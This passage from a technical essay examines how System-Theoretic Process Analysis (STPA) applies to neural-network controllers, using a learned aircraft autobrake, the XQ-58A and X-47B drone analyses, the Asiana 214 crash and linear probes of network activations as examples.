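If engineers want to keep an unrestricted circuit, the analyst can at least draw the inputs it might have. Leveson and Thomas allow arrows for inputs that are neither commands nor feedback, and these could include temperature, supply voltage, vibration and radio signals. The analyst must work out what can physically reach the circuit where it is installed, since the design documents won't mention these inputs. The list may be incomplete, but the analyst can investigate the inputs on it in step 4.

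### Step 3: the same unsafe actions

The Handbook's unsafe control actions for the Brake command apply unchanged to the learned autobrake. The earlier table lists four of them. The other two are UCA-5, too little braking during the landing roll, and UCA-6, uneven braking that can turn the aircraft. The contexts of all six are actual conditions, so none depends on the network's process model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists unsafe actions in the same way for advanced AI systems, whose internals are also hard to interpret.

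UCA-1 in the Handbook concerns an autobrake that does not brake during the landing roll "when the BSCU is armed". Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include the controller's state, and in a conventional BSCU "armed" may be a variable in the program. In a learned BSCU, the arming signal may be just another input to the network, which may not respond to it properly. The analyst should therefore define "armed" by the position of the crew's switch.

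### Contexts as combinations of variables

Writing unsafe actions as sentences leaves open whether the analyst has thought of every circumstance. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, proposes a more systematic method. He expresses an unsafe control action as four items, (S, T, CA, C):

- S, the source, is the controller.
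- T, the type, is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- C, the context, is a set of conditions, each of which gives one variable a value.

UCA-2 becomes (autobrake, provided, Brake, normal takeoff). The combination counts as unsafe only if it leads to one of the hazards from step 1.

Thomas's example is a controller that opens and closes train doors. The hazards are that the doors close on someone, that they open when the train is moving or away from a platform, and that passengers can't get out in an emergency. To analyse the command to open the doors, he uses three yes-or-no variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. These give eight contexts, which he can merge into five rows because some have the same answer.

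| Train | Emergency | Position | Contexts | Is it hazardous to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | 2 | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | 2 | Yes, assuming that passengers can escape into another car |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | 2 | No, but opening them too late is |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | 1 | No |

Opening the doors is therefore hazardous in five of the eight contexts. Thomas's type has only two values, so he handles timing separately by asking, for each row, whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late.

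For the doors not opening, he adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway, which doubles the number of contexts to 16. Here too, five are hazardous, and four of those involve a train that has stopped in an emergency. In the fifth, a train is at a platform with no emergency, but a person is in the doorway as the doors close. Without the fourth variable, this case would share a row with an ordinary stop at a platform, and an analyst could easily mark both as safe.

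A computer can generate all the combinations, and engineers then delete the ones that aren't hazardous. The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), so 16 contexts and two types give 128 combinations. Ten two-valued variables would give 1,024 contexts for each command. Thomas describes the engineers' task as trimming, but removing entries is enough only if the list of variables is complete.

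The table can also reveal conflicting requirements. If both giving and withholding a command are hazardous in some context, no controller can be safe there, whether neural network or conventional program. This happens with the autobrake when the crew abandons a takeoff above V1, because braking then falls under H-4.3 and failing to brake falls under H-4.1. The engineers have to decide which danger is worse. If they don't, the learned autobrake's behavior in that context will depend on how it happened to be trained.

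### Variables missing from the table

Thomas derives the variables in his table from the hazards, and they make up the controller's required process model. In a conventional project, programmers can use the same list when they write the code, so each row of the table describes a situation the program can recognise.

With a learned autobrake, the analyst can't take the variables from the controller, but can still derive them from the hazards and the physics of braking. H-4.1 requires the aircraft to slow down enough after landing, so the table needs to show whether the aircraft is landing and how fast it is moving. Water on the runway and the aircraft's weight affect how well it can brake, so the table needs to include them too. The resulting list shows what the autobrake ought to take into account, which may not be what the network responds to.

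A variable may be missing because the analyst overlooked something that affects the hazard, as if Thomas had left out the person in the doorway. The table may then label a dangerous command as safe. This can happen with any controller, and the remedy is to study the hazards and the process more closely.

An opaque controller may also respond to a variable unrelated to the hazard. Suppose the learned autobrake brakes promptly on grooved runways and late on smooth ones because of vibration in the wheel speed signal. Late braking is hazardous on both surfaces, so the table's entries are correct without a column for grooves, but the network behaves differently in two situations that share a row. Thompson's circuit similarly identified a tone correctly at one temperature and unreliably at another.

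An opaque controller limits how the analyst can use the table. With a conventional program, a reviewer can confirm that the code reads only the listed variables, so a correct response in one case is good evidence about the other cases in the same row. A reviewer cannot confirm this for an opaque controller. The row still specifies what the controller should do, but a correct response on one landing is weaker evidence about the next.

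### Outputs without a clear unit of action

The method also assumes that the analyst can say what the control action is. That is easy for train doors, but less so for a command that varies continuously. A real BSCU, for example, specifies how much braking to apply as well as when to brake. Leveson and Thomas deal with this by asking whether the command could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, which leads to UCA-5 and UCA-6.

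A network that replaces the whole BSCU is harder to fit into this scheme. It might set the pressure at eight wheels many times a second, with no signal that means "Brake". The analyst then has to choose how much pressure counts as braking and how long a drop must last to count as stopping. For example, a drop to zero for a twentieth of a second could be a normal release during a skid or the start of UCA-4, in which braking stops too soon.

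Listing every possible output is impractical. Ten pressure levels at each of eight wheels give 100 million combinations at any instant, before the analyst considers any context. Senczyszyn and colleagues faced the same problem with a drone. They note that a learned controller does not necessarily have separate control actions, and that analysing all its states and actions at once quickly becomes intractable, so they defined a broader action, "Obstacle Avoidance".

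Broad control actions are normal in STPA. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an analyst might begin with "climb" and later refine it into pitch and thrust commands. In a conventional design, engineers decide how to produce a climb from those commands, and the analyst can examine their decision. In a learned controller, training determines this, and nobody writes it down. Two outputs that both count as "climb" could differ in ways that affect safety.

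For the brakes, the analyst can define actions by their effects on the aircraft. The total braking force is relevant to H-4.1, and the difference between left and right is relevant to H-4.2. This reduces the eight pressures to two quantities calculated from them. Both could be acceptable while one brake takes too much of the load and overheats, so the analyst should also set a limit for each wheel.

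Unsafe actions are harder to identify when the controller is a neural autopilot. A single movement of a control surface may be part of a turn, a correction for a gust or both, so it can be unclear which action the autopilot is performing. An analyst can still set limits on the resulting flight, such as on bank angle or distance from terrain, but these describe the state of the aircraft more than any particular command. The analyst then learns less about which command was unsafe or when the autopilot should have sent a different one.

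### Constraints that an observer can check

The six constraints that follow from the autobrake's unsafe actions all refer to things that engineers can measure from outside it.

| Constraint on the autobrake | What engineers need to record |
|---|---|
| C-1: brake during the landing roll if armed | Arming switch, touchdown, Brake command |
| C-2: do not brake during a normal takeoff | Takeoff run, any decision to abandon it, Brake command |
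| C-3: start braking within a set time after touchdown | Time of touchdown, time of first Brake command |
| C-4: keep braking until the aircraft reaches taxi speed | Ground speed, time when the command ends |
| C-5: command at least a set level of braking in the landing roll | Commanded level of braking |
| C-6: do not brake unevenly in the landing roll | Commands for the left and right sides |

The engineers still have to fill in the time, taxi speed and braking level, as they would for conventional software. They can do this before anyone trains the network, and the constraints remain valid if they later retrain it or replace it with a different design. A recording of the autobrake violating a constraint proves that it is unsafe in that situation, even if nobody can explain why it did so.

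To check the constraints, engineers must measure conditions independently of the autobrake's own sensors. If the wheels hydroplane, a test that infers touchdown from wheel speed would record it late, and an autobrake that violated C-3 could appear to satisfy it. A camera beside the runway would show when the wheels touched the ground.

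## Loss scenarios when the controller's beliefs are unknown

A recording can prove that the learned autobrake stopped braking too early, but engineers need to know the cause to choose a repair. They look for causes in step 4 of STPA, the first step that depends heavily on what is inside the controller.

### What step 4 finds when engineers understand the controller

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a trial sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. They then compared their results with problems that had been found in operation but that they had not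 known about during the analysis.

The specialists found real flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that independent teams using existing methods had missed. They judged STPA better at exposing critical assumptions about software, and most believed it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice does. In the two 737 MAX crashes, false readings from a single sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down. Investigators could explain this because engineers knew how the software used the sensor.

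Withholding the operational problems made the trial a fairer test. However, its eleven key findings are the specialists' own judgements, without counts of what each method found. Thomas is also one of STPA's developers.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* analyses a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 and shows how much a team relies on being able to look up how the system works. The team disputed whether a roll command also moved the flaps. After they consulted the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller explained that the code contained such a command but that it was disabled. Nobody can settle a question about a neural network's weights by consulting documentation or asking a programmer.

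McCafferty and Bumgardner's team identified 73 unsafe control actions, mostly by the crew on the ground. For each, they listed flawed decisions separately from flawed feedback because this made it easier to choose a remedy. For instance, an operator might raise the flaps at too low a speed because a display shows the wrong airspeed. The team's remedy was to check the airspeed on a second display.

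### The four causes of a false belief

Leveson and Thomas's four causes of a flawed process model differ in how much an analyst can learn about them without opening the controller.

**Incorrect feedback** starts outside the controller, so the analyst can trace its causes as usual. A wheel speed sensor may fail, its bracket may shake, or an attacker may send a false signal. But the analyst can't see how the network resolves conflicting sensor signals. In a crosswind landing, one main wheel may touch down before the other, so one weight-on-wheels switch indicates "ground" and the other "air". A line of code determines whether one switch is enough in a conventional BSCU, but with a network, engineers have to try the combinations. Four on/off signals have only 16 combinations, but wheel speeds vary continuously and each signal can arrive at a different moment.

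**Correct feedback that the controller misreads or ignores** is the hardest cause to investigate from outside. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the controller may be switched off or busy, may misinterpret the feedback, or may have a process model with no part that the feedback could update. Engineers can record every signal that reaches the network. If the signals were right and the hardware was healthy but the command was wrong, the fault lies in how the network responds to its inputs. However, the recording won't show which of these explanations applies.

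**Feedback that doesn't arrive** is easier to analyze, because conventional code usually determines part of what happens. A typical network needs a number for every input, so a programmer must decide what to supply when a signal is missing. If the programmer chose zero, the network receives the same number from a failed wheel speed sensor as from a locked wheel. A reviewer can find this flaw by reading a few lines of the program that feeds the network, but has to test the network to learn how it responds to the substitute value.

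The analyst can find **feedback that the design never provided** by comparing the network's inputs with the required process model from step 2. If the anti-skid function receives wheel speeds but nothing about the aircraft's motion, the design has a gap whatever the network learned. The network may have found a substitute, such as a pattern in earlier wheel speeds, but nobody should rely on an unidentified substitute. The comparison is less informative when the input is present, because the network may have learned to ignore it.

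### When the wheel speed reads zero

In the Handbook's locked-wheel scenario, the autobrake takes a momentary wheel speed of zero to mean that the aircraft has stopped. In a conventional BSCU, a reviewer can search the code for whatever sets the value "stopped". If a rule sets it as soon as the wheel speed reads zero, an engineer can change the rule to require that the reading last for a second or that the inertial reference unit also show no movement. The reviewer can then check every other part of the program that uses the value.

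For the learned autobrake, the analyst can write only this much:

*The autobrake is armed and the aircraft is in its landing roll. The wheel speed momentarily reads zero during anti-skid braking. The autobrake stops braking, and the aircraft decelerates too little (H-4.1).*

Leveson and Thomas's version contains the words "because the BSCU incorrectly believes the aircraft has already come to a stop". Without them, the scenario describes two events in succession, and the claim that one caused the other is a hypothesis. Several explanations would fit the same recording:

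- The network responds to the zero reading itself.
- The network responds to the sharp fall in wheel speed just before the zero.
- The network responds to the drop in brake pressure when the anti-skid function releases the wheels, if brake pressure is one of its inputs.

Engineers can test these explanations by changing one signal at a time in a simulator. Even if the zero reading proves to be the trigger, they still won't know whether anything inside the network represents "stopped". They can't repair the rule directly, so they have to change the input, retrain the network or limit its output.

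A small program could change the input by replacing any very brief zero with the last non-zero reading. This would help if the network responds to the zero, but not if it responds to the brake pressure. Smoothing the whole signal would also soften the sharp fall, but it would delay the rise in measured wheel speed at touchdown. Leveson and Thomas list that delay among the reasons an autobrake may not detect a landing, so smoothing could remedy one loss scenario but cause another.

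Engineers could instead retrain the network on simulated landings with locked wheels. Tests of the old controller would then no longer be good evidence about the new one. In a conventional program, they could compare the old and new code and retest mainly the parts that the change affects. But retraining can alter any of a network's weights, so they would have to repeat the tests for every unsafe action in the list.

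Finally, a separate program could enforce a minimum brake pressure until the aircraft slows to taxi speed. It would need a ground speed measurement that doesn't come from the wheels, and it would have to allow the brief releases that anti-skid braking requires.

### False belief or flawed decision

Step 4 also looks for flaws in the control algorithm, the rule that turns beliefs into commands. From outside, an analyst can't separate these from flaws in belief. Let h be everything the controller has received so far, m its process model and u its command. In STPA's picture, a function f forms the process model from the inputs, and a control algorithm g chooses the command:

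m = f(h), u = g(m), and therefore u = g(f(h))

An observer can record h and u, but many different pairs of f and g produce the same commands. For example, two autobrakes might both release the brakes for good when the wheels lock:

| | What it concludes from locked wheels (f) | What it does next (g) | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobrake A | The aircraft has stopped | Releases the brakes, which is right for a stopped aircraft | Its way of detecting movement |
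| Autobrake B | The wheels are skidding | Releases the brakes and never reapplies them | Its rule for skids |

No recording of landings like these could distinguish A from B. A neural network may not contain two separate stages, in which case the question of which stage is at fault has no answer.

Even in conventional software, the boundary between a flawed control algorithm and a false belief is not always clear. Leveson and Thomas describe an autobrake that doesn't send a Brake command because it wrongly assumes an earlier one succeeded and the aircraft is already braking. They class this as a flaw in the control algorithm, although the wrong assumption looks like a false belief. The label hardly matters when the code is readable, since an engineer can find the faulty line either way.

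The Handbook gives three sources of control algorithm flaws: the programmers implement the specified algorithm wrongly, the specified algorithm is wrong, or it becomes unsuitable over time. For a learned network, engineers specify the training data and a measure of success, and training determines the algorithm, so there is no written algorithm to compare with the finished network.

Analysts can still investigate whether the network has become unsuitable over time. An airline may fit different tyres, the brakes may wear, or the aircraft may begin flying to shorter runways, while the network's weights stay the same. Analysts can list such changes without knowing anything about the network, and engineers can repeat their tests under the new conditions.

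The rest of step 4, including hardware failures and unsafe instructions from other controllers, stays almost the same. The autobrake may command braking correctly while a wiring error prevents the valves from receiving the command. A faulty hydraulic valve may apply the brakes during takeoff although no controller commanded it. Leveson and Thomas include all of these scenarios in their account of step 4, and analysts can identify them without knowing the autobrake's beliefs.

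### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Thomas has been developing a more formal structure for step 4 since at least 2016, partly because analysts found the usual search for scenarios too ad hoc. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) divides the possible scenarios for each unsafe action into four classes, defined by the inputs and outputs of each part of the control loop. For UCA-1, in which the armed autobrake doesn't command braking during the landing roll, the classes are as follows.

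| Class | Scenario for UCA-1 | Does the analyst need to open the autobrake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The inputs correctly show a landing roll, but the autobrake doesn't command braking | Yes, to explain the decision |
| Unsafe feedback | The aircraft is in its landing roll, but the inputs don't adequately show it | Not to find the misleading feedback, but its effect on the autobrake needs testing |
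| Unsafe control path | The autobrake commands braking, but the wheel brakes don't receive the command | No |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The wheel brakes receive the command, but don't respond properly | No |

Three yes-or-no questions are enough to place any scenario in one of these classes. Suppose the aircraft isn't braking as it should. If the wheel brakes received the command, the process is at fault. If the autobrake sent the command but the brakes didn't receive it, the control path is at fault. If the autobrake sent nothing, the evidence points to the controller if the autobrake's inputs showed the landing roll, and to the feedback if they didn't.

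The classes can overlap when a controller has several inputs, because Thomas's definition of unsafe controller behaviour requires only one input to be correct. For example, when an aircraft's wheels lock, the inertial reference unit correctly shows that the aircraft is moving, but the wheel speed reads zero. An analyst who starts from the inertial unit would classify this scenario as unsafe controller behaviour, while one who starts from the wheel speed would classify it as unsafe feedback.

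The Handbook contains the same ambiguity. It presents the locked wheels as an example of misinterpreted feedback and, a page later, as an example of a sensor reporting correct but misleading information. For an opaque autobrake, treating the locked wheels as a sensor problem is more useful because it leads to a signal engineers can change.

In Thomas's method, the analyst has to look inside the controller only when refining a scenario of unsafe controller behaviour, by asking why the controller would make that decision. On one project, experts answered this within 15 minutes, with explanations such as a default setting that overrides certain inputs. For more rigour, Thomas has the analyst examine the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and other inputs. If the controller is a network, its designers can describe its responsibilities,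 its inputs and any modes they programmed around it, but not its control algorithm, process model or interpretation of inputs.

The analyst stops refining a loss scenario at the controller's boundary, after identifying which combination of inputs would cause the unsafe action. Engineers can confirm the combination by supplying it to the network and recording the command. The analysis can therefore reach its usual end point even when the controller is opaque. However, without the beliefs and rules that would have guided the analyst to that combination, engineers have to search a much larger set of inputs.

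Unsafe feedback is easier to refine, as Thomas shows with the Mars Polar Lander. He supposes that the touchdown sensor worked as specified but signaled touchdown in the air. The specification then implies that the vibration exceeded a certain threshold. The analyst can ask the lander's engineers what could shake the legs that much during descent, and they would probably mention leg deployment and the parachute. The analyst doesn't need access to the software for this, but does need to know that the software would shut down the engines in response to the signal. The lander's requirements specified this behavior, but the analyst would need to test for it in a learned controller.

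Analysts may not have to refine every scenario. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) recommends looking for solutions to the broad scenarios first and adding detail only where none is found. One of his solutions for the lander is a mechanical device that would prevent engine cut-off before the craft had landed, whatever the software believed.

A similar device could prevent UCA-2, braking during a normal takeoff, by disconnecting the autobrake from the valves while the throttles are set for takeoff. Preventing UCA-1 is harder because, if the autobrake fails to brake, another controller with its own process model has to recognise the landing and brake instead.

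Thomas lists more than a dozen applications of his method, from nuclear plants to Google's software, and says that it found previously overlooked scenarios in every one. These include dangerous flaws in aircraft control systems that had been certified but had not yet entered service. The slides don't give enough detail to check these results, and they don't report results for learned controllers separately. Thomas acknowledges that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach.

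### Beliefs about the autobrake

Even if nobody can inspect the autobrake's process model, analysts can treat the autobrake as the controlled process and examine the process models of the people and programs that supervise it.

| Supervisor | What the supervisor needs to know | How the belief could be false | Useful feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Whether the autobrake is still braking | They mistake a lasting release for a brief anti-skid pulse | Commanded brake pressure and measured deceleration |
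| Maintenance inspector | Whether the autobrake behaves as it did when regulators approved it | Retraining or a new type of sensor has changed its responses | Version records and its responses to recorded landings |
| Monitoring program | Whether the aircraft is still moving fast | The program relies on the same wheel speed reading as the autobrake | Ground speed from a separate source |

Analysts can investigate these beliefs by reading the monitoring program's code and asking pilots and inspectors what they would conclude from a given display. Designers can then change the display, the procedure or the training.

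In one scenario in Leveson and Thomas's STPA Handbook, the crew leave the BSCU on when the brakes behave abnormally. A fault indication appears, but the operating procedures don't tell the crew to respond by switching the unit off. With a learned autobrake, the indication might never appear. A fault detector can recognise a dead sensor or a failed processor, but a network that misjudges a wet runway may be working as built. The crew would then have to notice the problem from the aircraft's deceleration, with little time to act.

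The opposite mistake, powering off a healthy BSCU when the crew needs its anti-skid function, is also dangerous. A learned autobrake might brake well but in a pattern that pilots have never felt, and they could mistake this for a malfunction. Letting pilots experience its normal behaviour in a simulator would address this without anyone having to explain the pattern.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, gives a teaching example with false beliefs at two levels. The onboard controller of the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft designed to land on aircraft carriers, abandons a landing despite low fuel because it believes the crosswind is too strong. It has no direct measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it infers it from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude.

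Meanwhile, the remote operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable. The controller does not send its crosswind estimate to the operator, so the operator expects the aircraft to land and delays the command to force a landing. The operator may request another landing, which the controller would abandon again.

If the X-47B's controller were an opaque network, an analyst could still identify the operator's false belief that the aircraft is about to land and recommend an alert whenever the controller commands an abort. But nobody would know that a crosswind estimate caused the abort, so nobody would think to show the operator that estimate or to measure the wind where the aircraft lands.

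A supervisor may also be wrong about which controller has control. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that a display for their model aircraft showed whether an automatic guidance unit was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so. The operator could therefore hand over control and wrongly assume that the unit had taken it. Under their procedure, the operator should expect that the unit will not take over.

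### The learned pilots of the XQ-58A

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks. Engineers had trained these networks, called agents, in simulation by deep reinforcement learning. The agents received information about the aircraft's state, its safety limits and nearby objects, and they commanded roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. Separate programmes had developed the agents and the aircraft.

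Bowers and Thomas applied STPA before the flight, in three sessions of four, five and two days that included training in the method. They treated an agent as "Black-box AI – could do anything at any time", and their control diagram shows its commands and feedback but no process model. In the slides, beliefs appear only in the X-47B example. They asked whether the protections around the agent could handle whatever it did. The protections included limits on its commands, automatic disconnection if the aircraft went too fast or left its permitted altitude range, and a remote pilot who could switch the agent off.

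The analysis found three weaknesses:

- The limiter kept each command between a minimum and a maximum but did not block dangerous combinations of commands. It also took no account of earlier commands, so the agent could have produced growing oscillations.
- The test team couldn't easily change the altitude and speed limits that triggered the automatic disconnection. They therefore couldn't test this protection without flying up to the real limits.
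- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed "autonomy mode", but this did not always mean that the agent was in control.

All three concern the system around the agent, and the confusing display is another way a supervisor can come to hold a false belief. The design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend applying STPA while engineers are still designing the system.

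If analysts assume that a controller could issue any command, they don't need to know its beliefs or explain its commands. This is a reasonable way to prepare a test flight with a remote pilot ready to take over and a second pilot watching from a chase plane. But it doesn't help the controller's developers find or correct its errors, and it gives analysts no way to tell which unsafe commands are more plausible than others.

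The same assumption would be very restrictive for the learned autobrake. The analyst would have to suppose that the autobrake could command full braking just above V1, when the crew might not be able to switch it off in time. Airlines could then use it only if something other than the crew prevented that command from reaching the brakes.

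## Conjecturing or reading the controller's beliefs

STPA analysts can't directly inspect a pilot's beliefs about the runway either, but they regularly write loss scenarios that depend on a pilot's false belief. They conjecture the belief from what the pilot sees, what he has learned and how people generally behave. Engineers could try the same with a learned autobrake. They could also record the network's activations and look for a pattern that represents the state of the aircraft.

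### How analysts conjecture a person's beliefs

The Handbook offers little guidance on why people act as they do, so France and Thomas (2017) proposed an extension to STPA in *Engineering for Humans*. With it, an analyst tries to work out why an unsafe action could have looked appropriate to the person at the time. They demonstrated the extension on pilots recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France 447.

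The extension divides a human controller into three parts: choosing actions, holding mental models, and updating those models. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) explains how to use it. The analyst first lists everything in the control structure that the controller has beliefs about. For each item, the analyst writes down the possible beliefs about its state (what it is doing now) and its behaviour (what it will do next). Then, for each unsafe control action, the analyst picks out the beliefs that could lead to it and uses three questions to turn each belief into a loss scenario. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) lists the prompts that go with these questions.

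| Question | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| How did the operator choose the action? | Goals and conflicts between them, available alternatives, time pressure, fatigue, and whether the person acted from habit, by a rule or by reasoning |
| What does the operator know or believe about the system? | The state of the process, how it behaves, the surroundings, and what other controllers are doing |
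| How did the operator come to believe it? | Which signals stand out, which ones the person expects and monitors, and how much effort it takes to get the information |

The method is also useful for comparing designs. In her master's thesis, *Engineering for humans*, France examined four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation and showed how each would affect the driver's contribution to safety.

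### A pilot who expected more thrust

Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, analyses the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco in 2013. The aircraft was above its planned descent path, so the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine thrust, then switched to HOLD mode, in which it does not move the levers.

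The autothrottle leaves HOLD only under certain conditions, such as when the autopilot is off and both pilots have switched off their flight directors, the displays that show what pitch and roll to fly. The pilot flying called for the flight directors to be switched off, which was standard procedure, and the pilot monitoring replied "okay". But the monitoring pilot's flight director stayed on, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

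At 500 feet, the aircraft reached the right path and speed, but it then sank below the path. The pilot flying raised the nose to slow the descent. Because the engines were still at idle, this made the aircraft lose speed. The crew tried to abandon the landing too late.

The unsafe control action is that the pilot flying commands pitch-up at low airspeed. Thomas presents the case as a control loop, and his findings fit the three questions well:

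- **Choice of action.** The pilot wanted to slow the descent, and raising the nose does this if thrust increases as well.
- **Beliefs.** He believed that thrust was rising or would rise to match the pitch. Behind this were two further beliefs, that the autothrottle would "wake up" by itself and that both flight directors were off.
- **Source of the beliefs.** Nothing showed him the state of the other pilot's flight director, and he had too little information to tell whether the autothrottle would leave HOLD.

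These answers suggest fixes, such as a display that shows each pilot the state of both flight directors. Concluding only that the pilot mishandled the approach would not have led to such fixes. Thomas warns that his account is oversimplified and covers a single action in the last seconds of a complex accident. He also knew how the flight ended, which makes it easier to find a belief that fits.

### What makes a guess about a person plausible

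To support a conjecture about a pilot's beliefs, analysts can check training records to see whether he was taught how the autothrottle leaves HOLD. They can also inspect the cockpit to find out what the displays would have shown, interview other pilots, and watch crews handle the same situation in a simulator.

Thomas describes the crash of American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10 whose left engine broke off during takeoff. The pilot followed the procedure for a failed engine and slowed to 153 knots, but the damage had also made the left wing's slats retract. Slats are panels on the front edge of a wing that let it fly more slowly without stalling, so the left wing's stall speed rose from 124 to 159 knots. A cockpit indicator still showed the slats extended, and the missing engine had powered both the slat warning light and the device that shakes the captain's control column before a stall.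 The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. Twelve other pilots later flew a recreation of the accident in a simulator, and none could prevent the crash.

An analyst can use those twelve flights to learn about a pilot who was not in the simulator, because pilots have similar training and senses. If twelve of them cannot save the aircraft, the cause probably lies in the aircraft and its cockpit, not in something peculiar to the man who flew it.

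Analysts can use shared human psychology to guess at people's beliefs even when they have little contact with them. Phillips and colleagues studied a Dutch port where truck drivers often ignore signs that divert them from a closed terminal to a holding area. They used port documents and three interviews with two representatives of the port's management to identify 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 loss scenarios. They conjectured, for example, that drivers might believe the terminal is about to reopen, or that heading for the holding area isn't the quickest way in. The analysts had no driver's account of these beliefs, but anyone who has been late can understand why a driver might hold them.

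Guessing a controller's beliefs has limits even when the controller is a person. Phillips and colleagues observe that an answer to any one of France's three questions also answers the other two. What a driver believes affects what he chooses, so an analyst cannot settle the belief and the choice separately. They also report France's remark that no internal algorithm can explain human decisions, because emotions, fatigue and expectations about other people affect those decisions.

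### Which of these supports exist for a learned autobrake

| Support | For a pilot | For a learned autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Syllabus, logbook, examination results | Training landings and scoring rule, often recorded in full |
| Displays | What the cockpit showed | Every number that reached the network, but not how it combined them |
| Interviews | The pilot or colleagues can explain what they expected | None |
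| Simulator sessions | Other pilots stand in for the original one | The same network can repeat the same landing thousands of times |
| Shared psychology | Analysts can imagine themselves in the pilot's seat | None |

Analysts have better records for the network than for the pilot, but for the network they have no substitute for interviews or a shared psychology. Whether the analogy holds depends mostly on how important the last row is.

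There is a good case that analysts can conjecture an automated controller's beliefs as they do a human's. STPA describes people and machines with the same control loop, and Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, claimed that his method for human controllers "applies equally as well to an automated controller". Thomas explains the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 in the same terms as the Asiana crash. An exploding tyre damaged the landing gear sensors, so the computer "believed" that the aircraft was flying. It ignored the pilots' command for reverse thrust and instead increased forward thrust.

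A trained network even resembles a person more closely than ordinary software does. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, distinguishes people's mental models, which experience and training develop, from those of technical controllers, which may be programmed and static. The autobrake's weights also come from training on examples. Harrington provides templates for loss scenarios with human controllers, and several of them fit the autobrake almost without change:

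- The controller has met this input before but not this situation, so it does not allow for the input having more than one possible cause. In the training landings, a wheel speed of zero may always have meant that the aircraft had stopped.
- The controller treats a reading as a direct sign of the system's state when it measures something else. Wheel speed usually matches aircraft speed, but not in a skid.
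- The controller comes to rely on one input because it has never met a situation in which it needed others as well. The network may have given the inertial reference unit almost no weight because the wheel speeds were enough in training.

These can happen to any controller, human or not, that learns from a limited set of examples, and engineers can look for evidence of them. If no training landing included locked wheels, the first conjecture becomes more plausible, much as it would if a pilot's logbook contained no landings on wet runways.

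But other templates concern fatigue, distraction, limited memory, or the assumption that a colleague has already done the job, none of which apply to the autobrake. Harrington also had no reason to write templates for errors that only a network would make, so the templates would not prompt an analyst to ask whether the autobrake responds to runway grooves.

The more basic objection is that this reasoning relies on the controller usually acting sensibly on its beliefs. Analysts work backwards from a person's action to a belief that would make it reasonable. This works for pilots because they want to land safely and usually act accordingly, so a pilot who raises the nose at low speed probably expects more thrust. Training selects a network for its score, which doesn't guarantee that each command makes sense given some belief about the aircraft. The autobrake may release the brakes because of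 a combination of sensor readings that corresponds to no belief. Analysts who ask what it must have believed will still find an answer, because they can nearly always invent one, as Virgo and colleagues' theorem about attributed beliefs suggests.

A plausible belief is some evidence about the cause when the controller is a pilot, but with a network it is only a reason to run a particular test. Conjecture is still worthwhile because, out of a vast number of possible landings, the three templates above suggest testing those with locked wheels, skids, or disagreement between wheel speed and the inertial unit. Analysts should keep an unsafe action on the list even if they can't think of a belief that would cause it.

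### Reading a variable out of the network

Researchers can sometimes check a conjecture directly with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some variable from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Suppose the learned autobrake has a memory of 64 numbers that it updates as readings arrive. Engineers run several thousand simulated landings and record those numbers at each moment, along with whether the aircraft was actually moving, which is known exactly in a simulation. They then train a probe to predict "moving" or "stopped" from the 64 numbers alone.

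The usual choice is a linear probe. For each possible answer k, it has a list of weights w_k, and it computes a score from the activations g:

score_k = w_k · g

The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

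A successful probe can still mislead. The variable may be easy to calculate from the sensor readings, in which case the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. Researchers check this by training a second probe on the network's raw inputs and comparing the two. The network may also contain the variable without using it. They check for this with an intervention test, changing the activations so that the probe's output changes and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

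### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both techniques to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

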